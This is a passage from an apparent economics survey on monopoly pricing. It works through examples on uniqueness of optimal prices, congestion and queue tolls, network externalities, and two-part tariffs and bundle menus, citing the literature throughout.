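Salas gives two ways to restore existence in the pessimistic case. The first applies when the follower's payoff is linear and the leader's decision affects only the follower's constraints. This covers a quota but not a price, which changes the payoff itself. The second assumes that the follower may settle for any choice within a small amount ε of the best payoff. Suppose the user in the example can buy any fraction of the unit, each worth its share of 10, and may forgo up to 0.02 of payoff. At a price p, the user then buys at least 1 − 0.02/(10 − p) of the unit. The provider's guaranteed profit is continuous in the price and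 highest at 9.60, where the user buys at least 0.95 of the unit and the provider earns at least 7.22. A price of 9.90 guarantees only 6.32, because the user gains less from each fraction and may buy as little as 0.8 of the unit. But if the user must buy all or nothing, the lowest price at which they may decline only moves from 10 to 9.98, and there is again no best pessimistic price.

When many users each want one unit, ties matter only if a noticeable share of them have exactly the same value. If values are spread smoothly, only a negligible fraction of users are indifferent at any given price, so total demand is continuous even though each user's choice jumps from one to zero. Ties do matter in the earlier example with demand min(1, 1/p), because all the buyers at the price H are indifferent and the calculation assumed that they buy.

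### A condition that leaves one best price

Let P(Q) be inverse demand, the price at which users buy Q units in total. Revenue is Q·P(Q). Selling a little more brings in the price of the extra units but lowers the price on all the others, so marginal revenue is P(Q) + Q·P′(Q). Its slope is

Q·P″(Q) + 2P′(Q).

If this is negative at every quantity, marginal revenue always falls as sales rise, so it can equal the constant marginal cost at only one quantity. Another sale adds to profit below that quantity and reduces profit above it, so there is one best quantity and hence one best price.

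Anderson and Renault note that the strict inequality matters for a single seller, while several competing firms that choose quantities have a unique equilibrium even if the expression is sometimes zero. If P(Q) = c + k/Q for some constant k, the expression is zero everywhere and profit is k at every quantity, so the provider is indifferent across a range of prices.

The condition is easier to compare with the earlier section when it is in terms of demand. Substituting P′ = 1/D′ and P″ = −D″/(D′)³ turns it into

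D·D″ < 2(D′)².

Log-concave demand satisfies D·D″ ≤ (D′)², which is stricter than the condition requires. Zou (2025), in *Log-concave functions and transformations thereof*, proves this implication for a provider whose users each want one unit. Log-concavity isn't necessary for uniqueness. Demand with a constant elasticity of 2 is not log-concave, but D·D″ is only 1.5 times (D′)², and the best price is unique. On the ρ scale of Anderson and Renault, log-concavity means ρ ≥ 0, while any ρ > −1 is enough for uniqueness.

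Under log-concavity, the result follows directly from the pricing condition p − c = D(p)/|D′(p)|. The left side rises with the price. The right side never rises, because log-concavity means that each further price increase drives away at least as large a fraction of sales as the one before. The two sides can therefore be equal at most once. Zou warns that profit need not be concave in price, although it is concave in quantity. With exponential demand, for example, the profit curve has a single peak but flattens out at high prices.

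An alternative condition uses elasticity. According to *A Class of Distributions for Linear Demand Markets* (2018), revenue has a single peak if the users' valuations have an increasing generalised failure rate. When each user wants one unit, that rate at a price p is the elasticity of demand, so the condition means that users become more price-sensitive, in percentage terms, as the price rises. The condition also works with a positive marginal cost, because the markup's share of the price, (p − c)/p, rises with p while the reciprocal of elasticity falls, so the Lerner rule has one solution. At prices where elasticity exceeds 1, the only ones a provider with costs would consider, the condition also makes marginal revenue fall with quantity. An analyst can check it from elasticities alone. van den Berg, in *On the Uniqueness of Optimal Prices Set by Monopolistic Sellers*, gives a further condition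 that covers a very wide range of valuations and also settles whether an auctioneer has one best minimum price when bidders' values are private and independent.

### Two ordinary users and two best prices

These conditions all concern total demand, and they can fail even when each user's demand is well behaved. Zou points out that a sum of log-concave functions need not be log-concave. In the running example, a provider serving either user alone would have one best price, but total demand has a kink at the price where user 2 drops out.

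If user 2's a is 8√2 − 6, or about 5.31, instead of 6 and everything else stays the same, two prices maximize the provider's profit. At any price below 5.31, both users buy, and profit is (p − 2)(15.31 − 2p). This peaks at a price of 2 + 2√2, about 4.83, where the provider sells 5.66 units at a markup of 2.83 and earns exactly 16. At prices from 5.31 to 10, only user 1 buys, and profit is (p − 2)(10 − p). This peaks at a price of 6, where the provider sells 4 units at a markup of 4 and also earns 16. Between the two peaks, profit falls to 15.53 at a price of 5.31, where user 2 stops buying.

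Profit has two peaks because marginal revenue falls to the marginal cost of 2 at two different sales levels. While only user 1 buys, marginal revenue falls from 10 and reaches 2 at 4 units, the first peak. It keeps falling to 0.63 at 4.69 units, the kink in demand, where the price is 5.31 and user 2 starts to buy. Beyond the kink, both users buy more when the price falls, so the provider needs only half as large a price cut to sell another unit. Marginal revenue therefore jumps to 2.97, then falls to 2 again at 5.66 units, the second peak. The provider loses 0.47 on the units between the first peak and the kink and gains 0.47 on the units between the kink and the second peak. The loss and gain are exactly equal, which is why the value 8√2 − 6 produces a tie.

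The same calculation gives a rule for any two users with demands a₁ − p and a₂ − p, where a₁ is the larger. The provider serves both only if a₂ − c is at least √2 − 1 times a₁ − c (about 41%). Kaftal and Pal (2008), in *Third Degree Price Discrimination in Linear‐Demand Markets*, work out the general case with any number of linear markets. Whether a single price serves a given market depends on the price at which demand falls to zero in each market and on each market's size, measured by the area under its demand curve.

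Near the tie, small changes in the market produce large changes in the price. If user 2's a is 5.33, the provider charges 4.83. If it is 5.30, the provider charges 6, which is 24% more even though demand is lower. Bonanno (1987), in *Monopoly Equilibria and Catastrophe Theory*, studied such jumps for a provider with many users who each want one unit. In one of his examples, supply is free, two-thirds of users have values spread evenly between 0 and 1/3, and the rest have values spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. A price of 1/4 sells to half the users and a price of 1/2 sells to a quarter, so both bring in 1/8 per user. If users become poorer in the right proportions, the price first drifts down and then jumps up.

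Ties are coincidences in the sense that, for any demand curve, a marginal cost drawn at random from a continuous range will almost never produce one. For each fixed quantity Q, the provider's profit is a straight line in its marginal cost c with slope −Q, and its best profit at each c is the highest of these lines. The best profit is therefore a convex function of c, and a tie between two quantities puts a kink in it. A convex function has at most countably many kinks, so ties occur at no more than countably many costs. In the example, the kink is at a cost of 2. The provider would choose the lower price at a cost of 1.99 and the higher price at 2.01.

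But Bonanno shows that ties can also be unavoidable. If two features of a market can vary, say one of demand and one of cost, the combinations that produce a tie typically form a curve in the plane, which he calls the Maxwell line. A market picked at random will not be on the line, but if its conditions drift from one side to the other, it must cross the line, and the price jumps when it does. Small changes to the profit function move the line without removing it. Earlier studies had found such jumps only for kinked demand curves like the one in the running example, but Bonanno's classification also covers smooth profit functions.

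### What a tie leaves undetermined

Both prices in the modified example are equilibrium prices, and they lead to quite different outcomes for the users.

| | Lower price | Higher price | Joint optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 4.83 | 6 | 2 |
| Units bought by user 1 | 5.17 | 4 | 8 |
| Units bought by user 2 | 0.49 | 0 | 3.31 |
| Provider's profit | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Surplus of user 1 | 13.37 | 8 | 32 |
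| Surplus of user 2 | 0.12 | 0 | 5.49 |
| Welfare | 29.49 | 24 | 37.49 |
| Efficiency ratio | 0.79 | 0.64 | 1 |

The theory predicts the provider's profit exactly, because the highest point of a profit curve has only one height, however many prices reach it. It does not predict welfare or either user's payoff. The provider could also pick between the two prices at random, with any odds, and since users see the price before they buy, that too is an equilibrium. Expected welfare can then be anything from 24 to 29.49. (Gundogan and colleagues' language-model provider can be in a similar position when it also sets a default amount of reasoning, since the equilibrium value is unique but the price may not be.)

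In this example the provider is indifferent between the two prices, while each user has only one best response to each price. The optimistic and pessimistic formulations don't help, because they settle ties among the users' responses. Every user prefers the lower price, but nothing in the model makes the provider choose it. In practice, something outside the model would decide. A small cost of billing each customer would lead the provider to choose 6, and a faint hope of selling more to user 2 next year would lead it to choose 4.83.

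When a game has several equilibria, the price of anarchy conventionally refers to the worst one, which here has an efficiency ratio of 0.64. The price of stability is the same measure for the best equilibrium, and here it is 0.79. Welfare differs by 5.49 between the best and worst equilibria, which a single efficiency figure would not show.

An exact tie is rare, but near-ties cause almost the same problem. With user 2's a at 5.33, the equilibrium is unique and the price is 4.83. A provider that slightly underestimates user 2's demand and charges 6 loses only 0.05 of a profit of 16.05, while the users together lose about 5.5. A researcher who knows costs and demand only approximately could therefore predict the provider's profit well but not whether user 2 gets any service.

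## Users who affect one another through congestion or network effects

So far, one user's purchase has affected another user only through the price. On a congested network, each unit that one user sends also slows down everyone else, so how much a user wants to buy depends on what the others buy. At each price the provider might announce, the users therefore play a game whose solution is a Nash equilibrium in the quantities they buy. The provider still reasons backwards, but the demand it faces at a price p is now total purchases in the users' equilibrium at p.

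### One equilibrium among the users

Demand at a given price is well defined only if the users' game has one equilibrium at that price. Suppose two users would each buy 4 units at the current price if they were alone, and each wants 2 units fewer for every unit the other buys. Neither wants to change if both buy 4/3 units, or if one buys 4 and the other buys none. At the same price, the provider sells 8/3 units in the first case and 4 in the second.

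Başar and Srikant rule this out for a network link with n users. The link has capacity nc, so c is the capacity per user, and X is total traffic. User i chooses a flow xᵢ to maximise

wᵢ·ln(1 + xᵢ) − 1/(nc − X) − p·xᵢ.

The first term is the user's benefit from traffic, where wᵢ measures how much the user values it. The second is the loss from delay, which grows without limit as traffic approaches capacity. The third is the amount the user pays the provider.

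Their proof replaces all the users' payoffs with a single function:

F = Σ wⱼ·ln(1 + xⱼ) − 1/(nc − X) − p·X.

F differs from user i's payoff only by the other users' benefits and bills, which user i's flow doesn't change. So when a user changes their flow, their payoff and F change by the same amount. A Nash equilibrium is therefore a point where no single user can raise F. Because F is smooth and strictly concave, the only such point is its peak. F falls without limit near full capacity, so the peak exists and lies below capacity. Shen and Başar use the same method in *Differentiated Internet Pricing Using a Hierarchical Network Game Model* for networks of any shape and for a provider that charges each user a different price.

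The users behave as if they were jointly maximising F, which differs from their joint payoff because it includes the delay cost only once, although all n users bear it.

A common function of this kind exists only if the users' effects on each other match. User 1's purchases must change the value of user 2's next unit by as much as user 2's purchases change the value of user 1's. Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, gives a condition that does not need this symmetry. Let mᵢ(x) be user i's marginal payoff, the gain from buying slightly more, when everyone's quantities are x. The condition is that for any two different sets of quantities x and y,

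Σ (mᵢ(x) − mᵢ(y))·(yᵢ − xᵢ) > 0.

Roughly, when quantities change, marginal payoffs must fall for users who buy more, or rise for users who buy less, by enough to outweigh any effects in the other direction.

There can be only one equilibrium. Suppose x and y were two different equilibria. At x, no user gains by moving towards y, so mᵢ(x)·(yᵢ − xᵢ) is at most zero for every user. At y, no user gains by moving towards x, so mᵢ(y)·(xᵢ − yᵢ) is also at most zero. Adding these terms over all users gives the sum in Rosen's condition, which would then be at most zero, but the condition requires it to be positive.

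Suppose there are two users and user i's marginal payoff is aᵢ − p − xᵢ + gᵢ·xⱼ, where gᵢ is the effect on that payoff of each unit the other user buys. Rosen's condition holds when g₁ + g₂ is between −2 and 2. It fails in the example with several equilibria, where both effects are −2 and the sum is −4. Rosen's condition can hold even when there is no common function, as when user 1 benefits from user 2's purchases but user 2 doesn't benefit from user 1's.

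*Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium* (Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan, 2016) extends the condition to other games. *Foundations of Variational Inequalities* (Sakos, 2025) proves uniqueness under a slightly stronger condition, that the sum exceeds a fixed multiple of the squared distance between x and y.

### Why a profit-seeking provider can be efficient

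Suppose a large population of identical users each want to send one unit and value it at R. Each user is too small to affect the delay alone, but when x users join, each bears a delay cost l(x). At a price p, users join until the last one is indifferent, so R − l(x) = p. Traffic researchers call this a Wardrop equilibrium. The provider has no costs and earns p·x, which equals x·(R − l(x)). Welfare is the total value of the service minus the total delay cost, which is also x·(R − l(x)). The provider therefore maximises welfare by maximising its revenue.

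Suppose each user values the service at R = 1 and bears a delay l(x) = x when a mass x of users joins. If access is free, users join until x = 1, where the delay cancels the full value of the service and welfare is 0. If the provider sets a price, its revenue is x(1 − x), which is highest at x = 1/2. It therefore charges 1/2, and welfare is 1/4, the most that any planner could achieve. The provider keeps all of this welfare, because each user gets a service worth 1, bears a delay of 1/2 and pays 1/2. Users gain nothing under either arrangement.

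The provider takes delay into account because it can charge for reducing it. If it raises the price and some users leave, the remaining users wait less and will pay extra, by exactly the value of the time they save. Identical users value that time equally, so the provider collects all of its value. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar (2005, *Competition and Efficiency in Congested Markets*) prove the same result for a provider that owns several parallel routes and prices each one, if delay on each route is a convex function of its traffic.

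### Users who value the service differently

Now suppose that users differ, and the x-th keenest user values the service at 1 − x. Delay is still x. At a price p, users join until 1 − x − x = p. The provider's revenue is x(1 − 2x), and welfare, the users' total value minus their total delay, is x − x²/2 − x².

| | Free access | Joint optimum | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
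| Users served | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Provider's revenue | 0 | 1/9 | 1/8 |
| Users' surplus | 1/8 | 1/18 | 1/32 |
| Welfare | 1/8 | 1/6 | 5/32 |
| Efficiency ratio | 0.75 | 1 | 0.94 |

The provider charges too much, but the result is closer to the optimum than free access is. Users would still prefer free access, and would favour the optimal toll of 1/3 only if they received the revenue, which would bring their total surplus to 1/6.

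The provider's price has two parts. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar (2004), in *Flow Control, Routing, and Performance with a For-profit Service Provider*, show that the price on each route equals

x·l′(x) + (total traffic) / Σ (1/|uⱼ″|).

The first part is an externality charge, the extra delay that one more unit imposes on all x units already on the route. A planner would charge only this. The second part is the monopoly markup, where uⱼ″ measures how quickly user j's marginal benefit falls and the sum covers everyone who buys. In the example, the provider's price leads to traffic of 1/4, and each part equals 1/4. The optimal toll is 1/3 because optimal traffic is larger, which raises the externality charge.

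More severe congestion brings welfare under the provider's price closer to the optimum. If delay is k·x instead of x, the provider's price loses a share 1/(4(1 + k)²) of the optimal welfare, and free access loses k²/(1 + k)². Without congestion (k = 0), these losses are 25% and zero. They are equal at k = 1/2, and for larger k the provider's price loses less.

Acemoglu and Ozdaglar's 2004 paper compares pricing by a single provider with free access when each user gets a benefit of xᵃ from a flow x and delay is the average flow raised to the power b. By their formula, with a = 0.5, welfare is 10% higher under the provider than under free access if delay is linear (b = 1) and 39% higher if b = 3. With a = 0.2 and linear delay, it is 5% lower under the provider. The paper also proves that if total delay, x·l(x), is convex, no user sends more than the optimal amount under the provider or less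 than that amount under free access.

### A link with many users

In Başar and Srikant's model, each user knows that their own traffic adds to the delay. A user who sends anything does so until wᵢ/(1 + xᵢ) = p + 1/(nc − X)². If everyone sends something, adding up these conditions gives the price at which total traffic is X:

p = W/(n + X) − 1/(nc − X)², where W is the sum of the wᵢ.

The provider picks the X that maximises p·X. Setting the derivative to zero gives a cubic equation:

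nW·(nc − X)³ = (nc + X)·(n + X)².

Revenue is strictly concave in X, so the cubic has a single relevant solution and the provider has one best price. When c = 1, the right-hand side becomes a perfect cube, and taking cube roots gives traffic per user of

X/n = 1 − 2/(1 + s), where s = (n²w)^(1/3) and w is the average of the wᵢ.

For users who all have w = 1, this gives the following results.

| Number of users | 8 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
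|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.527 | 0.502 | 0.500 |
| Traffic per user, provider | 0.600 | 0.980 | 0.9998 |
| Traffic per user, joint optimum | 0.559 | 0.956 | 0.9986 |
| Delay cost per user, provider | 0.313 | 0.051 | 0.005 |
| Efficiency ratio | 0.981 | 0.976 | 0.995 |

The last row follows from Başar and Srikant's model, though they do not compare welfare. At a price of zero, users would fill the link until the harm from delay exceeded the total benefit of their traffic, whether there were 8 users or a million.

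Unlike in the previous example, the provider sells slightly too much. Every user bears the same delay cost however little they send, so shorter delays barely change what they would pay for one more unit. The provider therefore can't charge users for most of the benefit they get when a higher price shortens delays.

Because the benefit is logarithmic, traffic approaches capacity as the number of users grows. Without delay, a user would buy w/p − 1 units and spend w − p, so the provider earns more by cutting the price until the link is almost full. For any capacity per user c, the price tends to w/(c + 1), where users would buy the whole capacity if there were no delay.

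The loss vanishes because the planner also nearly fills the link and because delay becomes negligible. With c = 1 and w = 1, the unused share of the link shrinks roughly as 2/n^(2/3). But the link grows with n, so the unused capacity grows roughly as 2·n^(1/3) units, and delay falls. All users pay the same price, so the last unit is worth almost the same to each of them, and reallocating capacity among them would help little.

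This result depends heavily on the benefit function. Suppose each user's benefit were 10x − x²/2, as for user 1 in the running example, and the link could carry 8 units per user. A provider with no costs would then sell 5 units to each user at a price of 5 and leave three-eighths of the link idle, however many users there were. The efficiency ratio would stay near 0.78.

In Başar and Srikant's model, revenue per unit of capacity rises towards w/(c + 1) as the number of users grows. If this limit exceeds the cost of a unit of capacity, the provider gains by expanding the link as users join. The single-link version, *Revenue-maximizing pricing and capacity expansion in a many-users regime* (2002), finds the same incentive. The 2002 network version has several links in a row, and some users cross all of them and pay for each. Total traffic is again the solution to a cubic equation.

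### Queues that customers can and cannot see

Economists first worked out the provider's toll for a queue. Naor (1969), in *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls*, considers customers who arrive at random at a single server, see how many people are ahead of them, and either join or leave for good. Suppose one customer arrives per minute and service takes one minute, both on average. Service is worth 9 to each customer, and each minute spent waiting or being served costs 1. A customer who finds i people there expects to spend i + 1 minutes, and joins if 9 minus the toll is at least i + 1.

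| | Free access | Joint optimum | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toll | 0 | above 5, up to 6 | 7 |
| Most people present | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Welfare per minute | 3.60 | 5.25 | 5.00 |
| Efficiency ratio | 0.69 | 1 | 0.95 |

Naor proves that the provider's queue is never longer than the optimal one, which is never longer than the queue under free access. *Social and Monopoly Optimization in Observable Queues* looks for the properties that produce this ordering in queues that do not fit Naor's assumptions.

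The provider sets the toll too high even though the customers are identical, because what each would pay to join depends on the queue they find. At a toll of 7, a customer who finds nobody there keeps a surplus of 1, and one who finds one person keeps nothing. To admit a third person, the provider would have to cut the toll to 6 for everyone. According to *To Queue or Not to Queue*, a survey of the field, the gap from the joint optimum disappears if the provider can vary the toll with the length of the queue.

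If customers can't see the queue, they all expect the same time in the system when they decide whether to join. With λ customers joining per minute, that time averages 1/(1 − λ) minutes. The provider can charge 9 − 1/(1 − λ), so revenue is λ·(9 − 1/(1 − λ)), which equals welfare. Both are highest at λ = 2/3, where the toll is 6 and welfare is 4 per minute. With free access, customers would join until the average time reached 9 minutes, and welfare would be 0.

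Hilderbrand and Edelson (1975), in *Congestion Tolls for Poisson Queuing Processes*, showed that the provider's toll equals the optimal one if customers value their time equally and the provider can charge a two-part tariff. A single toll is enough in the basic case, where customers can't see the queue before deciding whether to join. The second charge matters if they can pay to look at the queue first. When customers value their time differently, the provider's toll can be higher than, equal to or lower than the optimal one.

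A monopolist's toll can be below the joint optimum. The toll depends on the customer who is just willing to join, so a shorter wait raises it only by what that customer would pay for the time saved. If that customer is patient and most others are in a hurry, the provider undervalues the time a higher toll would save them, and this can lower the toll by more than the usual monopoly markup raises it.

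Chen and Frank (1995), in *Monopoly Pricing When Customers Queue*, find that a provider with a queue that customers cannot see charges the efficient price when customers' payoffs are linear in money and waiting time. With other preferences, such as those of customers who discount the future, it may charge too much or too little.

The provider can sometimes also choose whether customers see the queue. With the numbers above, it earns 4.67 per minute with a visible queue and 4 with a hidden one, so it would show the queue. If customers arrived half as often, it would earn 3.00 with a visible queue and 3.50 with a hidden one, so it would hide the queue. Few customers would then face a long wait, and hiding the queue stops them from leaving when they find one. *To Queue or Not to Queue* describes Refael Hassin's finding that, at some arrival rates, the provider hides the queue although showing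 it would raise welfare, but it never shows the queue when hiding it would raise welfare.

### When a second provider lowers welfare

Acemoglu and Ozdaglar's 2005 paper compares one provider with two rival providers when one unit of traffic can take either of two routes. The delay is x²/3 on the first route and 2x/3 on the second, where x is the traffic on that route. The optimum puts 2/3 of the traffic on the first route, and a single provider that owns both routes sets prices that produce this split. If two rival providers own one route each, only 0.58 of the traffic takes the first route.

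Each rival has a reason to raise its price that the single owner did not have. When the first provider charges more, some of its users move to the second route and slow it down. That makes the alternative worse for the users who stayed, so the first provider can charge them more. Each provider therefore adds a markup equal to its own traffic times the rate at which delay rises on the rival's route. The two markups usually differ, which makes the split of traffic between the routes inefficient.

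If each user values the trip at 1, replacing one owner with two competing owners lowers welfare from 0.827 to 0.817. But prices fall from 0.85 and 0.78 to 0.61 and 0.44, which raises user surplus from 0 to 0.28, so a regulator who cares about users would choose the duopoly.

The loss can be larger. Suppose the first route has no delay and the second has a delay of 3x/2 when it carries traffic x. Welfare is highest, at 1, when everyone takes the first route. With rival owners, the first charges 1 and the second 1/2, and a third of the traffic takes the second route and bears a delay of 1/2. Welfare is 5/6, and the users gain nothing. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar prove that 5/6 is the worst case for any number of routes and owners, as long as each owner sets a definite price. If delay rises very steeply, owners may choose prices at random in every equilibrium, and some of the resulting price combinations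 can lose almost all the welfare.

These users are identical, so a single owner is efficient. When users' values differ, a single owner also adds the ordinary markup, which competition would reduce. The 5/6 result therefore doesn't show that monopoly is better for congested networks in general.

### Purchases that benefit other users

Some services, such as messaging networks, become more valuable to each user as others use them more. Suppose that in the running example, each unit one user buys raises the value of each unit the other buys by 1/3. The provider's best price is still 5, but user 1 now buys 6 units and user 2 buys 3, and profit rises from 18 to 27.

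Welfare rises from 31 to 49.5, but the efficiency ratio falls from 0.775 to 0.45. The joint optimum is now 19.2 units for user 1 and 16.8 for user 2, with welfare of 110.4. Under congestion, some of the purchases that the markup discouraged were excessive. Here users buy too little even without the markup, because they ignore how their use benefits each other, and the markup makes them buy even less. A price equal to the marginal cost of 2 no longer leads to the optimum and gives a ratio of only 0.75. To reach the optimum, a planner would have to pay users to use the service, at 3.6 per unit for user 1 and 4.4 per unit for user 2.

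Candogan, Bimpikis and Ozdaglar (2011), in *Optimal Pricing in Networks with Externalities*, study a provider that can charge each user a different price per unit when users' purchases affect one another. They derive the best prices from each user's Bonacich centrality, which counts direct and indirect links and gives less weight to more distant ones. The provider may give discounts to central users because their purchases lead others to buy more.

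In the running example, suppose each unit user 2 buys raises the value of each of user 1's units by 2/3, while user 1's purchases don't affect user 2. The provider's best personal prices are then 7.25 for user 1 and 2.25 for user 2, compared with 6 and 4 without any influence. The provider sells to user 2 at barely more than cost because user 2's purchases make the service more valuable to user 1, who then pays a higher price. If the effect were 0.8 instead of 2/3, user 2's price would be 1.71, which is below cost.

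Candogan and colleagues also measure how much a provider gains from knowing the network. In the one-way example, a provider that ignored the influence and charged 6 and 4 would earn 25.3, compared with 28.5 at the best prices. But when each user raises the other's value by 1/3, each user's discount for influencing the other cancels the surcharge for being influenced, so the best prices are still 6 and 4 and the provider gains nothing from knowing the network. The paper also considers a provider that can charge only two prices, full and discounted, and must decide who gets the discount.

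A provider that can set each user's quantity as well as the price can earn much more. *Targeting in social networks with anonymized information* (2020) shows that its profit then equals the total surplus, so it chooses the joint optimum. In the two-way example, it would offer user 1 a bundle of 19.2 units for 115.2 and user 2 a bundle of 16.8 units for 67.2. The prices per unit are again 6 and 4, but each user must take the whole bundle or nothing. If user 2 refuses, user 1's bundle is worth only 7.7, far below its price, so both refusing is also an equilibrium.

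## Personal prices, fixed fees, menus and resale

With one price per unit for everyone, the provider in the running example can sell more only by earning less on every unit it already sells. Other tariffs separate the gain from selling more from the loss on existing sales. The table shows the results for the same two users and a marginal cost of 2, assuming nobody can resell.

| Tariff | Terms | Profit | Consumer surplus | Welfare |
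|---|---|---|---|---|
| One price per unit | 5 | 18 | 13 | 31 |
| A personal price per unit | 6 for user 1, 4 for user 2 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| One two-part tariff that keeps both users | fee 2, price 4 | 20 | 16 | 36 |
| The most profitable two-part tariff | fee 32, price 2 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| The most profitable menu of bundles | 8 units for 48 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| A personal fee | fees 32 and 8, price 2 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

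With personal fees, the provider sells units at cost and charges each user a fee equal to that user's gain from buying them. User 1 buys 8 units and pays a fee of 32, and user 2 buys 4 units and pays a fee of 8. Because the provider collects the whole surplus, it maximizes that surplus, as the planner would. The efficiency ratio is therefore 1, and the users get nothing. This scheme, known as first-degree price discrimination, requires the provider to know each user's benefit function and assumes that users accept a deal that leaves them no better off.

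With personal prices per unit, or third-degree price discrimination, the provider applies the markup rule to each user separately. It earns 2 more than with one price, but welfare falls by 1. Total sales are still 6 units, but they are misallocated, because user 1 stops buying when the next unit is worth 6, while user 2 buys units worth as little as 4. Personal prices can raise welfare when a single price would shut someone out. If user 2's a is 5, for example, the single price excludes user 2, while personal prices of 6 and 3.50 let user 2 buy 1.5 units and raise welfare from 24 to 27.4.

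### Admission fees and rides

Oi (1971), in *A Disneyland Dilemma*, asked whether the owner of an amusement park should charge for admission, for rides or for both. If all visitors are alike, the owner should, as above, price rides at marginal cost and set the admission fee equal to each visitor's surplus. Choosing one fee and one ride price is harder when visitors differ.

In the first case, the provider keeps both users, so the fee can't exceed user 2's surplus. At a price of 2 the fee is 8, and profit is 16. If the provider raises the price by a tiny amount ε, user 2 pays 4ε more for its 4 units, so the fee must fall by 4ε to keep user 2 from leaving. The provider therefore gains nothing from user 2. User 1 pays 8ε more for its 8 units and 4ε less in the fee, so the provider gains 4ε. It loses almost nothing on the units that users stop buying, because the markup is still close to zero.

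The provider keeps raising the price until it reaches 4. There user 1 buys 6 units and user 2 buys 2, so a further increase again brings in 4ε. It also costs 2ε units of sales at a markup of 2, which cancels the gain. Oi's general condition, with N users of whom the smallest accounts for a share s of sales, is

(p − c)/p = (1 − N·s)/elasticity.

This is the ordinary markup rule with the right-hand side scaled down. In the example, N·s is 1/2 and the elasticity is 1, so the markup is half the price. If all users buy the same amount, N·s is 1 and the price equals marginal cost.

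The provider may earn more by excluding small users. Keeping user 2 limits the fee to 2 and profit to 20. Without user 2, the provider can return to a price of 2, charge a fee of 32 and earn 32. User 2 stays away because it would gain only 8 at that price before the fee.

The price can be below marginal cost. Suppose user 2 instead demands 14 − 2p units. At a price of 2, which equals marginal cost, this user buys 10 units and gains 25, while user 1 buys 8 units and gains 32. Charging each user a fee of 25 earns the provider 50. If the provider cuts the price to 1, it loses 1 on each of 21 units, but it can raise the fee to 36 and earn 51. Selling below cost is more profitable here because the user whose gain limits the fee also buys more units. Oi treated this as a curiosity. Cassou and Hause (1999), in *Uniform Two-Part Tariffs and below Marginal Cost Prices*, worked out every case with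 two types of user whose demands are linear, and found that pricing below cost is best for the provider in large parts of the range.

A provider that charges one price needs to know only the elasticity of demand. To set a two-part tariff, it also needs to know how surplus is distributed across users, because this determines how many leave when the fee rises. Oi suggests finding the tariff by trial and error, raising the fee until users start to leave, then adjusting the price to see whether profit improves.

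### Whether a fixed fee raises welfare

Oi argued that, income effects aside, a uniform two-part tariff is preferable to a single monopoly price because its price per unit is closer to cost. Ordover and Panzar, in *On the Nonlinear Pricing of Inputs*, cite Leland and Meyer's similar result that, under fairly general conditions, a two-part tariff gives higher welfare than a uniform price. Welfare can be lower, though, if the provider serves fewer users under the two-part tariff. If user 2's a is 7 instead of 6, the most profitable single price is 5.25, both users buy and welfare is 33.9. The most profitable two-part tariff still serves only user 1, and profit and welfare are both 32.

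Ordover and Panzar also cite Willig's proof that, for any uniform price other than marginal cost, some price schedule makes nobody worse off and somebody better off. In the running example, the provider can keep its price of 5 for each user's first 6 units and charge 2 for any units after that. User 2 still buys 1 unit and pays the same. User 1 now buys 8 units instead of 5, pays 34 and gains 14 instead of 12.5. Profit rises from 18 to 21, and welfare from 31 to 35.5.

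For user 1, this schedule is equivalent to a price of 2 plus a fee of 18, which is the price difference of 3 times the first 6 units. Oi uses this equivalence to explain the falling block rates of public utilities, which capture part of large users' surplus as a fixed fee would, without driving away small users. Willig's result does not imply that a provider will choose the schedule that makes nobody worse off, and here the provider prefers to serve user 1 alone and earn 32.

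Oi interprets IBM's computer rentals similarly. IBM charged a monthly fee that included some machine time, plus a surcharge for any hours beyond it. The surcharge could be a way to collect more from heavy users, or it could just reflect the cost of the extra hours. Oi notes that telling the two apart would take a careful study of costs and profits.

### Menus for users the provider cannot tell apart

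A provider that knows there is one user of each kind, but not which is which, can't charge personal fees, because user 1 would claim to be user 2 and pay 8 instead of 32. The provider can instead offer several bundles, each a quantity with a total payment, and let users choose. This is second-degree price discrimination, and *Monopoly with Incomplete Information* (Maskin and Riley, 1984) gives the standard treatment.

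Suppose the small bundle, meant for user 2, contains q units. The provider can charge user 2 the bundle's full value, 6q − q²/2. User 1 values the same bundle at 10q − q²/2, so would gain 4q by buying it at that price. To keep user 1 from choosing the small bundle, the provider must price the large one so that user 1 gains at least 4q from it.

That gain doesn't depend on the size of the large bundle. The provider keeps the rest of the surplus from user 1 and so makes it as large as possible by selling user 1 the efficient 8 units. It earns 32 − 4q from user 1 and 4q − q²/2 from user 2, for a total of

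32 − q²/2.

This is highest when q is zero. The first unit in the small bundle would earn almost 4 from user 2 but force the provider to leave 4 more with user 1. Each later unit would earn less from user 2 and still leave 4 more with user 1. So the provider offers only one bundle, 8 units for 48, which gives the same result as the best two-part tariff. User 2 gets nothing, although 4 units would be worth 8 more to user 2 than they cost.

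The example is exactly at the point where the small bundle disappears. If user 2's a is 7 instead, the provider has to leave user 1 a gain of only 3q, and total profit is 32 + 2q − q²/2. Profit is highest at q = 2, so the provider offers 2 units for 12 and 8 units for 42. User 2 gets 2 units instead of the efficient 5, welfare is 40 out of a possible 44.5, and profit is 34. In this case the menu gives higher welfare and higher profit than either the two-part tariff or the single price.

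The best menu also depends on how many users of each type there are. With a back at 6 but two users like user 2 for each user like user 1, the provider sells 2 units to each small user, because it now earns twice as much from small bundles while giving up the same amount on the large one. Maskin and Riley show that the small bundle shrinks as large users become relatively more common, until it reaches zero. They prove that in general every type except the largest buys too little. The provider can charge each type only as much as keeps it from switching to the next smaller bundle. No larger type exists that might switch to the largest bundle, so the provider has no reason to distort it.

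Their formula also covers a continuous range of users. Suppose benefits are a·x − x²/2 as before, and users' values of a are spread evenly between 2 and 10. The efficient quantity is a − 2, but the provider sells 2a − 12 units to users whose a is above 6 and nothing to the rest. It charges a total of 6q − q²/4 for q units, so the price per unit falls from 6 for tiny purchases to 4 for 8 units, an ordinary quantity discount.

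| Per user, on average | Best single price (4.67) | Best schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | 4.74 | 5.33 |
| Consumer surplus | 3.16 | 2.67 |
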